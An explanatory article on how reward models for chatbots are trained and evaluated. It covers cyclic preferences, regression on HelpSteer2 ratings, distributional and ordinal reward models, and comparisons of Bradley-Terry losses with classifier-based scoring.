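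The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the scorer's input. Its experiment uses data from Bai and colleagues, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers trained three ordinary scorers and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

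| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The scorer trained on both sets isn't told which criterion produced each label, so its single score is a compromise that doesn't show the disagreement in the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response, and ranked responses by a value near the bottom of that distribution. The better of two versions cut the rate of harmful choices to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

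### Does one person have cyclic preferences?

The best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences is an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. Participants chose between five gambles, two at a time, and saw each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between. Tversky counted a participant as preferring whichever gamble in a pair they chose more than half the time, and reported that some participants' preferences were intransitive.

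In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue that this test can find cycles where there are none. They describe a professor who meets a student three times a week, always at the closer of two proposed places. She teaches in a different building each day, so her order of preference changes, and over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time. This is the Condorcet example with three days in place of three annotators.

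They therefore ask whether any mixture of consistent rankings could produce the observed choices. Every such mixture satisfies the triangle inequality:

$$P(x \succ y) + P(y \succ z) - P(x \succ z) \le 1.$$

The professor barely passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another professor chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Those choices contain no cycle, but they fail, with 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies. Across the sets of choices they tested, violations were no more common than the 5% expected by chance.

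Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, notes that this method assumes people draw a new ranking at random for each choice, which may be wrong if a person's state of mind lasts for several questions. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. But *Risky decision making*, a later paper on choices between gambles, cites several attempts that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. Overall, there is little firm evidence that a person holds a cyclic preference at any one moment.

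The professor is entirely rational, but a single score for each meeting place still can't reproduce her choices unless the model also takes the day as an input. Ranyard and Taylor's participants may also be switching between consistent rankings, and a scalar model would still fit their choices badly.

Ordinary preference datasets can't show whether preferences form cycles. As Sun and colleagues note, a typical response appears in only one comparison, whereas detecting a cycle requires at least three responses and all three comparisons between them. When labelers rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT, the format prevents any one labeler's ranking from containing a cycle.

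### Do groups have cyclic preferences?

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues estimated that, with three responses, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. This estimate treats every division as equally likely, which may not hold for real populations.

Their main theorem is that, with at least three labelers who each draw a ranking at random, the probability that the majority preferences contain a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The result holds if all rankings are equally likely. It also holds if each response has a weight, within fixed limits, and labelers build their rankings from the top by repeatedly picking a remaining response with probability proportional to its weight.

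The theorem supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. If labelers rank by weight in this way, the probability that a random labeler prefers one response to another is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. The model therefore fits the population, and a scorer could learn these probabilities from enough labels. The cycles appear because the majority of a small panel is a noisy measure of the population. A single cycle among hundreds of responses is also enough to satisfy the theorem, even if it affects no response a user would see.

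Direct measurements of intransitivity would be better evidence, but they are scarce for chatbot responses. Intransitivity can be strong in competitive games. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, estimated that more than 70% of groups of three professional players of the strategy game *StarCraft II* violate a strict form of transitivity, though not all of these are full cycles. Players can choose strategies to counter a particular opponent, but chatbot responses don't adapt to each other, so any cycles among them would have to come from people using different criteria.

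People use different criteria on some questions. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, analyzed human answers to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own ranking. The ranking with the most weight, 59%, favors children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors doctors and executives over them. A mixture like this can produce cycles, but even if it doesn't, a single score would blend the two rankings.

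### Do language-model judges have cyclic preferences?

Researchers can ask a language model to judge the same pairs as often as they like, so cycles are much easier to measure in these judges. These cycles matter for reward models because developers also use language models to label training data.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models compare three chatbots' answers to the same instructions. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to reduce position bias, a judge's tendency to favor a response because of where it appears. GPT-4-Turbo gave intransitive verdicts on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce intransitive verdicts 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's probably reflect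 an inability to tell the answers apart.

At GPT-4-Turbo's rate, cycles limit accuracy only slightly. A ranking must get at least one pair in three wrong in each cyclic case, so a rate of 8% lowers its accuracy by at least 2.8 percentage points. Ordinary disagreement among labelers limits accuracy much more. When Xu and colleagues averaged the stronger judge's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 chatbots.

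Chawla and colleagues asked whether noise alone could explain such inconsistencies. They had seven open-weight models choose the funnier joke, answer Moral Machine dilemmas, and compare city populations and isotope half-lives. Each of the four tasks had 50 items, and the models judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt. The researchers then measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, a condition that choices must satisfy if they come from a single set of scores with independent noise. In nearly every case the shortfall was larger than noise could explain, and it persisted when they held the prompt and the order fixed.

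This tests for violations of strong transitivity, only some of which are cycles. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B was asked whom to sacrifice and chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The size of the effect also varies greatly. With the prompt and order fixed, the average excess shortfall was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

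The paper's explanation is that each model switches between several consistent rankings, much like the professor. A mixture of up to five rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, and the gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. On factual questions, the extra rankings are mistakes. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

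Switching between rankings doesn't explain every violation. For Gemma 4 31B, the mixture method found only one ranking on the moral dilemmas, yet the model's choices there still violated strong transitivity about 3 percentage points more often than noise would produce.

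## How does a reward model learn from absolute ratings?

Comparisons don't record how good each response is. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra, 2026) gives the example of three items A, B and C with scores of 0, 5 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Wins and losses would show that B beats both A and C, but not that C's score is much closer to B's than A's is. A regression reward model learns from the ratings themselves. It still gives each response a single number, so it can't represent cyclic preferences, but it needs no assumption about how people choose between two responses.

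### Collecting the ratings

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that NVIDIA built for this purpose, with 10,681 prompts and two responses to each. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A 4 for helpfulness means perfectly helpful, a 3 mostly helpful and a 0 not helpful. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points.

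Agreement was poor at first. Wang and colleagues measured it with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The weighting treats a disagreement between ratings of 0 and 4 as 16 times as bad as one between 0 and 1.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
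| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The improvements included writing clearer guidelines, removing unreliable annotators and keeping only the three ratings closest to each other. The final filter removed the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. In total, the team and its contractor threw away about half of the annotations.

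### Training on squared error

The network is the same as a comparison-trained scorer's, except that its head has five outputs, one for each attribute. NVIDIA calls this a SteerLM regression model, after SteerLM, a method for training language models to write responses with requested attribute values.

Training minimizes the squared difference between the outputs and the ratings:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} (r_i - l_i)^2,$$

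where rᵢ is the predicted value of attribute i and lᵢ is its rating. Suppose a response has a helpfulness rating of 3 and the model predicts 1.8. The squared error is 1.44 and its derivative is 2 × (1.8 − 3) = −2.4, so the training step raises the prediction. If the model had predicted 4.2, the derivative would be +2.4 and the step would lower the prediction just as strongly. Bradley-Terry training has no such target, and it keeps widening the gap between a chosen and a rejected response however large the gap already is.

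Absolute ratings fix both the zero point and the size of a unit on the reward model's score scale. For example, adding 100 to every score would greatly increase the loss against the ratings, but it leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. Responses don't need to come in pairs, since each has its own target.

Wang and colleagues trained one reward model from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and another from NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4. The models scored 88.8% and 92.0%, respectively, on RewardBench, excluding its section of older test sets. NVIDIA released the larger one as Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which had the highest accuracy on the benchmark at the time, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024).

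To rank responses, developers have to combine the five outputs into one number. Wang and colleagues used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, so predictions of 3, 3 and 4 give a total of 6.15. They chose the weights that best separated the chosen and rejected responses in RewardBench, so accuracy measured on RewardBench with the same weights is somewhat inflated.

They also argued that a separate output for verbosity helps the model tell length apart from quality, which may be true, but the extra outputs don't seem to improve accuracy. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a newer 70B Llama model. The version with helpfulness as its only output scored 93.0%, and the version with all five outputs scored 92.4%.

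### What an absolute score is good for

When a reward model is trained by regression on absolute ratings, a response that scores 4 on one prompt should be better than a response that scores 2 on another. This may not hold for a model trained on comparisons, because its zero point can differ from prompt to prompt.

NVIDIA relied on scores being comparable across prompts when it trained its Nemotron-4 chat model. More than 98% of the fine-tuning data was synthetic, and there was too much of it for people to check. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored the synthetic dialogues, and the developers discarded those below a fixed threshold. With a Bradley-Terry scorer, the same threshold could be strict for one prompt and lenient for another. Developers could still use such a scorer to keep the best of several responses to each prompt, but they couldn't tell from its scores whether the best response was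 good.

The developers also used the scores to compare the difficulty of prompts. They had the chatbot Mixtral answer a set of synthetic prompts and a set of prompts from real users, and its answers to the real prompts had a lower average helpfulness score. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* concludes that the real prompts were harder, which is reasonable if the reward model is about equally accurate on both sets.

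The scores are also easier to interpret. The regression models in *HelpSteer2-Preference* typically gave scores between 0 and 4, while the best Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.50 to 2.654. That model started as a regression model for helpfulness but lost the original scale during later training on comparisons and a final step that exaggerated the changes to its weights. But staying between 0 and 4 is only a weak test of a regression model, because annotators might not give a 3 to the responses that the model scores as 3.

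### What ratings miss

Annotators use rating scales differently. Suppose a strict annotator rates everything one point lower than a generous one. If each of them compares the same two responses, this doesn't affect which response they prefer. But if each rates one of two equally good responses, the ratings might be 2 and 3, and the model is trained on a difference that comes only from the annotators. HelpSteer2 reduces this problem by averaging several people's ratings and having each annotator rate both responses to a prompt in a row.

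Rating scales also produce ties. Suppose each response is independently rated good or bad, and the odds of a good rating are e^r(A) to 1 for A and e^r(B) to 1 for B. Chen and colleagues prove that if the two ratings differ, the probability that A has the better one is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. This is because the probability of a good rating for A and a bad one for B is proportional to e^r(A), and the probability of the reverse is proportional to e^r(B). But a scale this coarse can hide a lot, because two responses that are equally likely to be rated good will tie at least half the time.

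A five-level scale produces fewer ties, but still many. When Wang and colleagues converted HelpSteer2's training data into comparisons, they had to discard every pair with equal helpfulness ratings, which left 7,221 of about 10,100 pairs. Many of the discarded pairs probably contained a real preference, because when the annotators compared the two responses directly, they consistently preferred one in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

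These direct comparisons also recorded how much better the preferred response was, from "slightly better" to "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) presents a way to train scorers on such graded labels. The labels measure only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so they still don't fix the zero point.

The prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean rating, which doesn't show how much annotators disagree. If half of annotators would rate a response 0 and the other half would rate it 4, the best prediction is 2, the same as for a response that everyone would rate 2.

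*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed HelpSteer2's individual ratings, including those removed from the public version. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of pairs, not counting pairs where everyone saw at most a slight difference. In a sample of these cases that the researchers read, most disagreements came from taste or ambiguous prompts. Verbosity played a part in 44% of the sample, and errors in the responses in only 24%. The filtering that raised HelpSteer2's agreement to 0.791 therefore probably removed many real differences of opinion along with annotators' mistakes.

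A regression model trained on the averaged ratings scored two responses almost as far apart when annotators disagreed about them as when they agreed. The average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better response, and 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one and some the other. Training on every individual rating didn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues used a small gap between the scores as a sign of disagreement, it distinguished divisive pairs from agreed ones slightly worse than chance.

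### Predicting a distribution of ratings

A single score can't show whether annotators disagreed, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with five probabilities, one for each possible rating, and trained the model to match the distribution of the annotators' ratings. They treated a response as divisive if the model gave high probability to both the lowest and the highest rating. Given one pair of responses that annotators disagreed on and one that they agreed on, this method identified the divisive pair about 65% of the time, compared with 48% to 49% for the regression models. It was slightly less accurate than those models at predicting which response annotators prefer, at 65.9% compared with 66.9% to 67.5%.

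The classifier is far from reliable, but it can help people find divisive prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran it on responses to the prompts in WildBench, a chatbot benchmark, and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether the chatbot should comply or refuse, and 8 were ambiguous requests.

Quantile regression describes the distribution in a different way. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the ratings fall, so the 0.9 quantile is higher than 90% of them. To learn the quantile for a share τ, the model minimizes

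$$\text{loss}_\tau = \begin{cases} \tau\,(l - q) & \text{if } l \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q - l) & \text{if } l < q,\end{cases}$$

where q is the prediction and l the rating. For τ = 0.9, a prediction that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. Raising q slightly saves τ for each rating above it and costs 1 − τ for each rating below it. These effects balance when a share τ of the ratings lies below q, which is the definition of the quantile.

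In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) started with an 8B Llama 3 reward model already trained on comparisons, froze its backbone, and fitted 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes. A small network weights the attributes based on the prompt. The score is the average of the combined quantiles.

This model reached 91.2% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the original scorer. But ArmoRM, which has a similar design and predicts one number per attribute, had already reached 90.8%. So most of the gain probably comes from the rating data and the weighting network, and little from the quantiles.

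It's also unclear how much human disagreement the quantiles capture. Dorka leaves training on conflicting ratings of the same response to future work, so the model has to infer the spread from ratings of similar responses. The model combines attributes by averaging their quantiles level by level, which can also hide disagreement. If one attribute is certain to be 0 and another certain to be 1, equal weights give a certain 0.5 rather than an even chance of 0 or 1.

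The distribution can still be useful in training. Dorka trained one policy to maximize the average score and another to maximize a risk-averse score, the average of −e^(−λr), where r is the reward and a larger λ puts more weight on low rewards. The second policy's responses had about the same average score as the first's, but their low quantiles were higher. Dorka measured this with the same reward model used in training, so the experiment doesn't show that people would see fewer bad responses. Quantile models remain in use, and *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compares a 27B version with other reward models.

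A language model can also give a distribution over ratings without a new head. The developer asks it for a rating and reads the probabilities that the output layer assigns to the rating tokens. The score is the expected rating, the average of the ratings weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model gives each of two responses a 60% chance of a 3, with the other 40% on a 4 for the first response and on a 2 for the second. The most likely rating is 3 for both, but the expected ratings are 3.4 and 2.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) also argues for expected ratings because they capture such differences. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the mean of the distribution was more accurate than the most likely judgment in 92 of 120 cases. Those tests used general language models as judges, without training them as reward models.

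### The ordinal probabilistic reward model

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), from February 2026, turns this method into a trained reward model. The prompt contains the conversation, one response and a scale on which 1 to 3 is bad, 4 to 6 normal and 7 to 9 good. The model takes the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 9 and rescales them to add up to 1. Unlike a regression model, it learns from comparisons. The probability that A beats B is the probability that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

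$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_A(s) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p_B(t).$$

For example, suppose A has an even chance of a 6 or an 8, and B has a 40% chance of a 5 and a 60% chance of a 7. If A gets a 6, it wins 40% of the time, and if it gets an 8, it always wins. A's overall chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7.

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the chosen response. Moving a small probability ε from rating k to k + 1 in A's distribution raises P(A ≻ B) by ε × p_B(k), so training moves chosen responses up the scale and rejected ones down. Equal ratings count as a win for neither response, so the loss also penalizes ties.

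The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the continuous version, in which scores can take any value. Suppose the scores of A and B are r(A) and r(B) plus independent Gumbel noise, like the annotators' biases in the derivation of the Bradley-Terry model. A's score minus B's then follows a logistic distribution with mean r(A) − r(B). A wins if this difference is above zero, which happens with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)).

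In the Bradley-Terry model, all responses have score distributions of the same shape, and only the position varies. The more general model can also give a response a wide distribution or one with two peaks. The proof doesn't carry over exactly to nine ratings, because some of the probability then goes to ties.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on 130,000 comparisons. Their 32B model averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, against 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best earlier model in their comparison. Training the same 32B backbone with the Bradley-Terry loss, a fairer test, lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on each benchmark. Using the most likely rating instead of the expected rating lowered it by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because it produced so many ties.

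Comparisons alone don't teach the model what a 7 means, so the scale gets its meaning only from the prompt and the backbone's pretraining. To anchor the scale, the researchers labeled the responses as good, normal or bad and trained the model to put its probability in the matching part of the scale. At first, the target included only pairs of ratings in which both responses fell in their labeled ranges. But if A is good and B is normal, any rating from 7 to 9 beats any from 4 to 6, so training doesn't reward separating A and B further. They therefore extended the target to a larger, triangular set of rating pairs, which does reward further separation. They call this region flooding.

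Region flooding improved the scale more than the ranking. The 32B model's average accuracy slipped to 73.9%, as it improved on tasks with checkable answers but got worse on RewardBench. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and how often it was right about a response's quality level, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. GPT-4o produced most of the training labels and helped verify the test labels, so part of this improvement may be closer agreement with GPT-4o. For a smaller test, human experts selected 100 good and 100 bad responses. The model trained without the quality labels generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5, whereas the model trained with them scored most good responses between 7 and 9 and most bad ones between 1 and 3.

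## Do ratings or comparisons train the better scorer when the data are matched?

Ratings and comparisons usually come from different datasets, so a difference between two scorers may be due to the prompts, the responses or the annotators. A fair test needs the same responses labeled both ways. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang and colleagues, provides such labels, and its best scorer trained on ratings was about as accurate as its best trained on comparisons.

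### The same responses, labeled twice

After rating both responses to a prompt, HelpSteer2's annotators also compared them, choosing one of six options from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They couldn't declare a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid. Under the guidelines, they were to prioritize instruction-following, then correctness, and to choose "slightly better" only when the responses didn't differ in either.

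Annotators agreed only moderately at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar votes for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those votes were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average vote rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training, with a kappa of 0.878. The helpfulness ratings had a kappa of 0.791, but both figures were calculated after heavy filtering, so they don't show that comparing is easier than rating.

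Ratings and comparisons mostly agree. Preference strength correlates at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, perhaps partly because the annotators had just given those ratings. Comparisons add the most information where the ratings tie, since annotators still preferred one response in nearly half of those pairs.

The data aren't perfectly matched, because a regression model can learn from a pair of equally good responses and a Bradley-Terry model can't learn much from one. The regression models trained for two passes over all of HelpSteer2, about 10,100 pairs. The comparison-trained scorers trained on a third fewer pairs, and for only one pass because a second caused overfitting.

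### Using the strength of a preference

The plain Bradley-Terry loss ignores whether the chosen response was slightly or much better. Wang and colleagues also tried two losses that use this information. If Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", the losses are

$$\text{margin loss} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \text{scaled loss} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta).$$

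The margin loss stays high until the gap between the scores exceeds m. The scaled loss acts as if a strong preference appeared three times in the data. Suppose m is 3, annotators found A much better than B, and the model scores A one point higher. The margin loss is 2.13 even though the model has the order right, while the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model instead scores A three points lower, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15. The scaled loss therefore puts more of the penalty on serious mistakes. It also gives less weight to slight preferences, which are more likely to be labeling errors.

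All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench, where the overall score is the average of the four categories.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
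| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Joint pairwise, label only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

Regression beats plain Bradley-Terry by 1.5 points on average, but the scaled loss removes most of that gap. The amount of information in the labels therefore seems to matter more than their format. The gap also varies by category. Plain Bradley-Terry is 3.9 points behind regression on Chat-Hard but 2.1 points ahead on reasoning, where it has the best score in the table.

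The joint pairwise model reads both responses and outputs the number of the better one. Although it could compare the responses directly, it did worse than every scorer. Training it to also write the annotators' justifications lowered its score further, to between 86.1 and 88.4. Wang and colleagues suspect that judging and comparing two responses in one step is harder to learn, and note that a dataset of about 6,600 examples may be too small to answer the question.

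### How much is one point worth?

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so the accuracy of a model that scores about 93% has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of test pairs alone. Some of this error cancels when two models are tested on the same pairs, but the 0.3-point gap between regression and scaled Bradley-Terry is still too small to rank them. The 1.5-point gap between regression and plain Bradley-Terry is better evidence of a real difference.

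Wang and colleagues' model selection adds more uncertainty. For each method, they tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of each model on RewardBench, and reported the highest score. Each figure in the table may therefore be the best of 12 scores, and without repeated runs, we can't tell how much scores vary by chance. They later found 42 training prompts that shared a seven-word sequence with a RewardBench prompt. Removing these, 0.42% of the prompts, lowered the best score in the table from 93.7 to 93.3.

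Even a larger gap can reflect how the benchmark was labeled. Skywork's 27B scorer beat the best NVIDIA model by 5.7 points on Chat-Hard, but the two were within 2.2 points on the subsets labeled by humans. Most of the difference came from the subsets labeled by GPT-4, where Skywork's model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points, probably because its training data also included GPT-4's judgments.

The benefit of the scaled loss is more convincing because it appeared with two different starting models. The scaled loss improved on the plain loss by 1.2 points when training started from the chat model and by 1.0 when training started from the regression model.

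### Ratings first, then comparisons

The highest score in the table, 93.7, came from training on ratings and then on comparisons. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, because when Wang and colleagues replaced the direct comparisons with pairs derived from the ratings, the second stage produced a score of 92.9, no better than the regression model it started from. The direct comparisons apparently contained information that the ratings lacked.

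The order of the stages matters too. Training on comparisons first and ratings second gave only 92.2. A Bradley-Terry model can produce scores as low as −35, so its first predictions of ratings between 0 and 4 may be far off, and the resulting updates can destroy some of what it has learned.

A final step, called ExPO, raised the best model's RewardBench score by 0.4 points to 94.1, the highest on the leaderboard in October 2024. ExPO moves the model's weights further in the direction that training on comparisons had already moved them. The researchers searched in two rounds for how far to move them, so the gain is weak evidence for the method. The finished model's scores were no longer on the rating scale, and a RewardBench response that scored −15 was equally likely to be chosen or rejected.

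Direct comparisons also trained a better policy than ratings did. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts with responses graded by an AI judge, the DPO policy trained on direct comparisons scored 52.8, and the one trained on pairs derived from ratings scored 47.7. Both scored below the original Llama model, which scored 55.7.

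With the best reward model, the policy trained with REINFORCE scored 85.0, while the one trained with PPO scored only 58.6. REINFORCE is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. Changing the algorithm therefore made far more difference here than one would expect from a one-point difference on RewardBench.

### How can one comparison per response be enough?

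In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a chatbot leaderboard that ranked 130 models using 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model. A dataset of 40,000 pairs has 80,000 responses. If each response had its own separately fitted score, training would raise every winner's score and lower every loser's without limit, and no comparison would link one pair to another. Estimating separate scores for N responses takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but the dataset has only N/2.

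Reward models avoid this problem because they compute the score from the text. With a linear head on a frozen backbone, the Bradley-Terry probability is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h_A - h_B)\big),$$

where h_A and h_B are the hidden states of the two responses. This is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two vectors. For an 8B Llama backbone, the 40,000 comparisons have to determine 4,096 weights instead of 80,000 scores, and the same weights can then score a new response.

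Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for small neural networks on fixed embeddings, which are vectors that represent a prompt and response. If the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, and training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss, the predicted preferences approach the real ones as the number of comparisons n grows. The learned score differences also approach the true ones across most of the embedding space. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

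$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}},$$

where d is the number of dimensions, β measures how smooth the reward is, and a larger α means that fewer preferences are close to unanimous.

This guarantee is very weak for large embeddings. With β = 2, α = 1 and d = 4,096, the exponent is about −0.001, and halving the bound would take about 2¹⁰²⁵ times as much data. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle but can't explain why tens of thousands of comparisons are enough in practice. They are probably enough because pretraining has already arranged the embeddings so that quality depends on relatively few directions.

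### Does only the order of the scores matter?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. If r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one, every pair of responses with different true rewards must satisfy

$$\big(\hat r(A) - \hat r(B)\big)\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) > 0.$$

Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward meets this condition. For example, cubing every score would change the gaps between scores but not their order, so best-of-n would still return the same response.

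The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, which usually maximizes average reward. For example, if one way of answering always earns a reward of 2 and another earns 1 or 4 with equal probability, the second has the higher average, 2.5. If the reward model scores the 4 as 2.5, the three rewards stay in the same order, but the second average falls to 1.75 and the policy learns to answer the first way.

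Nobody can observe the true order, so training relies on noisy labels. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model agrees closely enough with the labels, it must also mostly agree with the true order, but their conditions are demanding. For example, agreement with the true order is guaranteed to be close to 70% if the model matches 99.5% of the labels and annotators are right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

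### Classifying winners and losers separately

If only the order matters, the Bradley-Terry loss is optional. Sun and colleagues propose a simpler method, which splits each comparison into two independent examples: the chosen response with the label "winner" and the rejected one with the label "loser". An ordinary classifier then learns to predict the label from one response, and the log-odds of "winner" serve as the score s. For a neural network, the loss for one pair is

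$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(s(\text{chosen})\big) - \log \sigma\big(-s(\text{rejected})\big).$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7. Bradley-Terry training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with the same weight, 0.378. The classifier pushes the chosen score up with a weight of 0.23 and the rejected score down with a weight of 0.67, because a rejected response should score below zero. Classifier training also fixes the zero point, so a response that scores zero wins half its comparisons.

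The classifier estimates how often a response beats the alternatives it is typically compared with. If all the responses to a prompt are compared with the same mix of alternatives, better responses win more often, so the classifier ranks the responses correctly. The method discards which alternative each response was compared with, and a mediocre response can be labeled a "winner" because the alternative was terrible. But developers can use any standard classifier, including decision trees.

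Sun and colleagues compared the methods in over 12,000 experiments. Six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each) responded to prompts from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data. Gemma 2B turned the responses into fixed embeddings, and the scorers were small three-layer networks or sets of decision trees built with LightGBM. Existing reward models provided the annotations, with deliberate errors that were more common when two responses had similar scores. To evaluate each trained scorer, the same reward models scored the response it picked from 500.

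The classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley-Terry scorers, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Label error rates ranged from 5% to 38%, and real preference data is probably nearer the upper end. At the default noise level, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

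The classifiers' success is surprising because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They chose the better response with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the true gap in reward and β here measures the annotator's skill. Bradley-Terry may have done worse because it overfitted or because its settings were poor. Sun and colleagues used one untuned configuration for all their networks. The experiments don't show what happens when developers fine-tune a whole backbone, and none of them used absolute ratings.

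### Comparing answers to different prompts

Neither method requires the two responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues found that scorers picked better responses when they were trained on comparisons between responses to different prompts rather than to the same prompt. One model's answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes labeling mistakes more likely. In one of their calculations, doubling the spread in response quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%.

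They tested this explanation by generating ten responses per prompt and choosing which two to compare. When they chose the two middle-ranked responses, comparisons within a prompt often failed to train a useful scorer, and comparisons across prompts helped a lot. When they chose the best and worst responses, the advantage of comparing across prompts mostly disappeared. Randomly chosen pairs had gaps in quality about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs.

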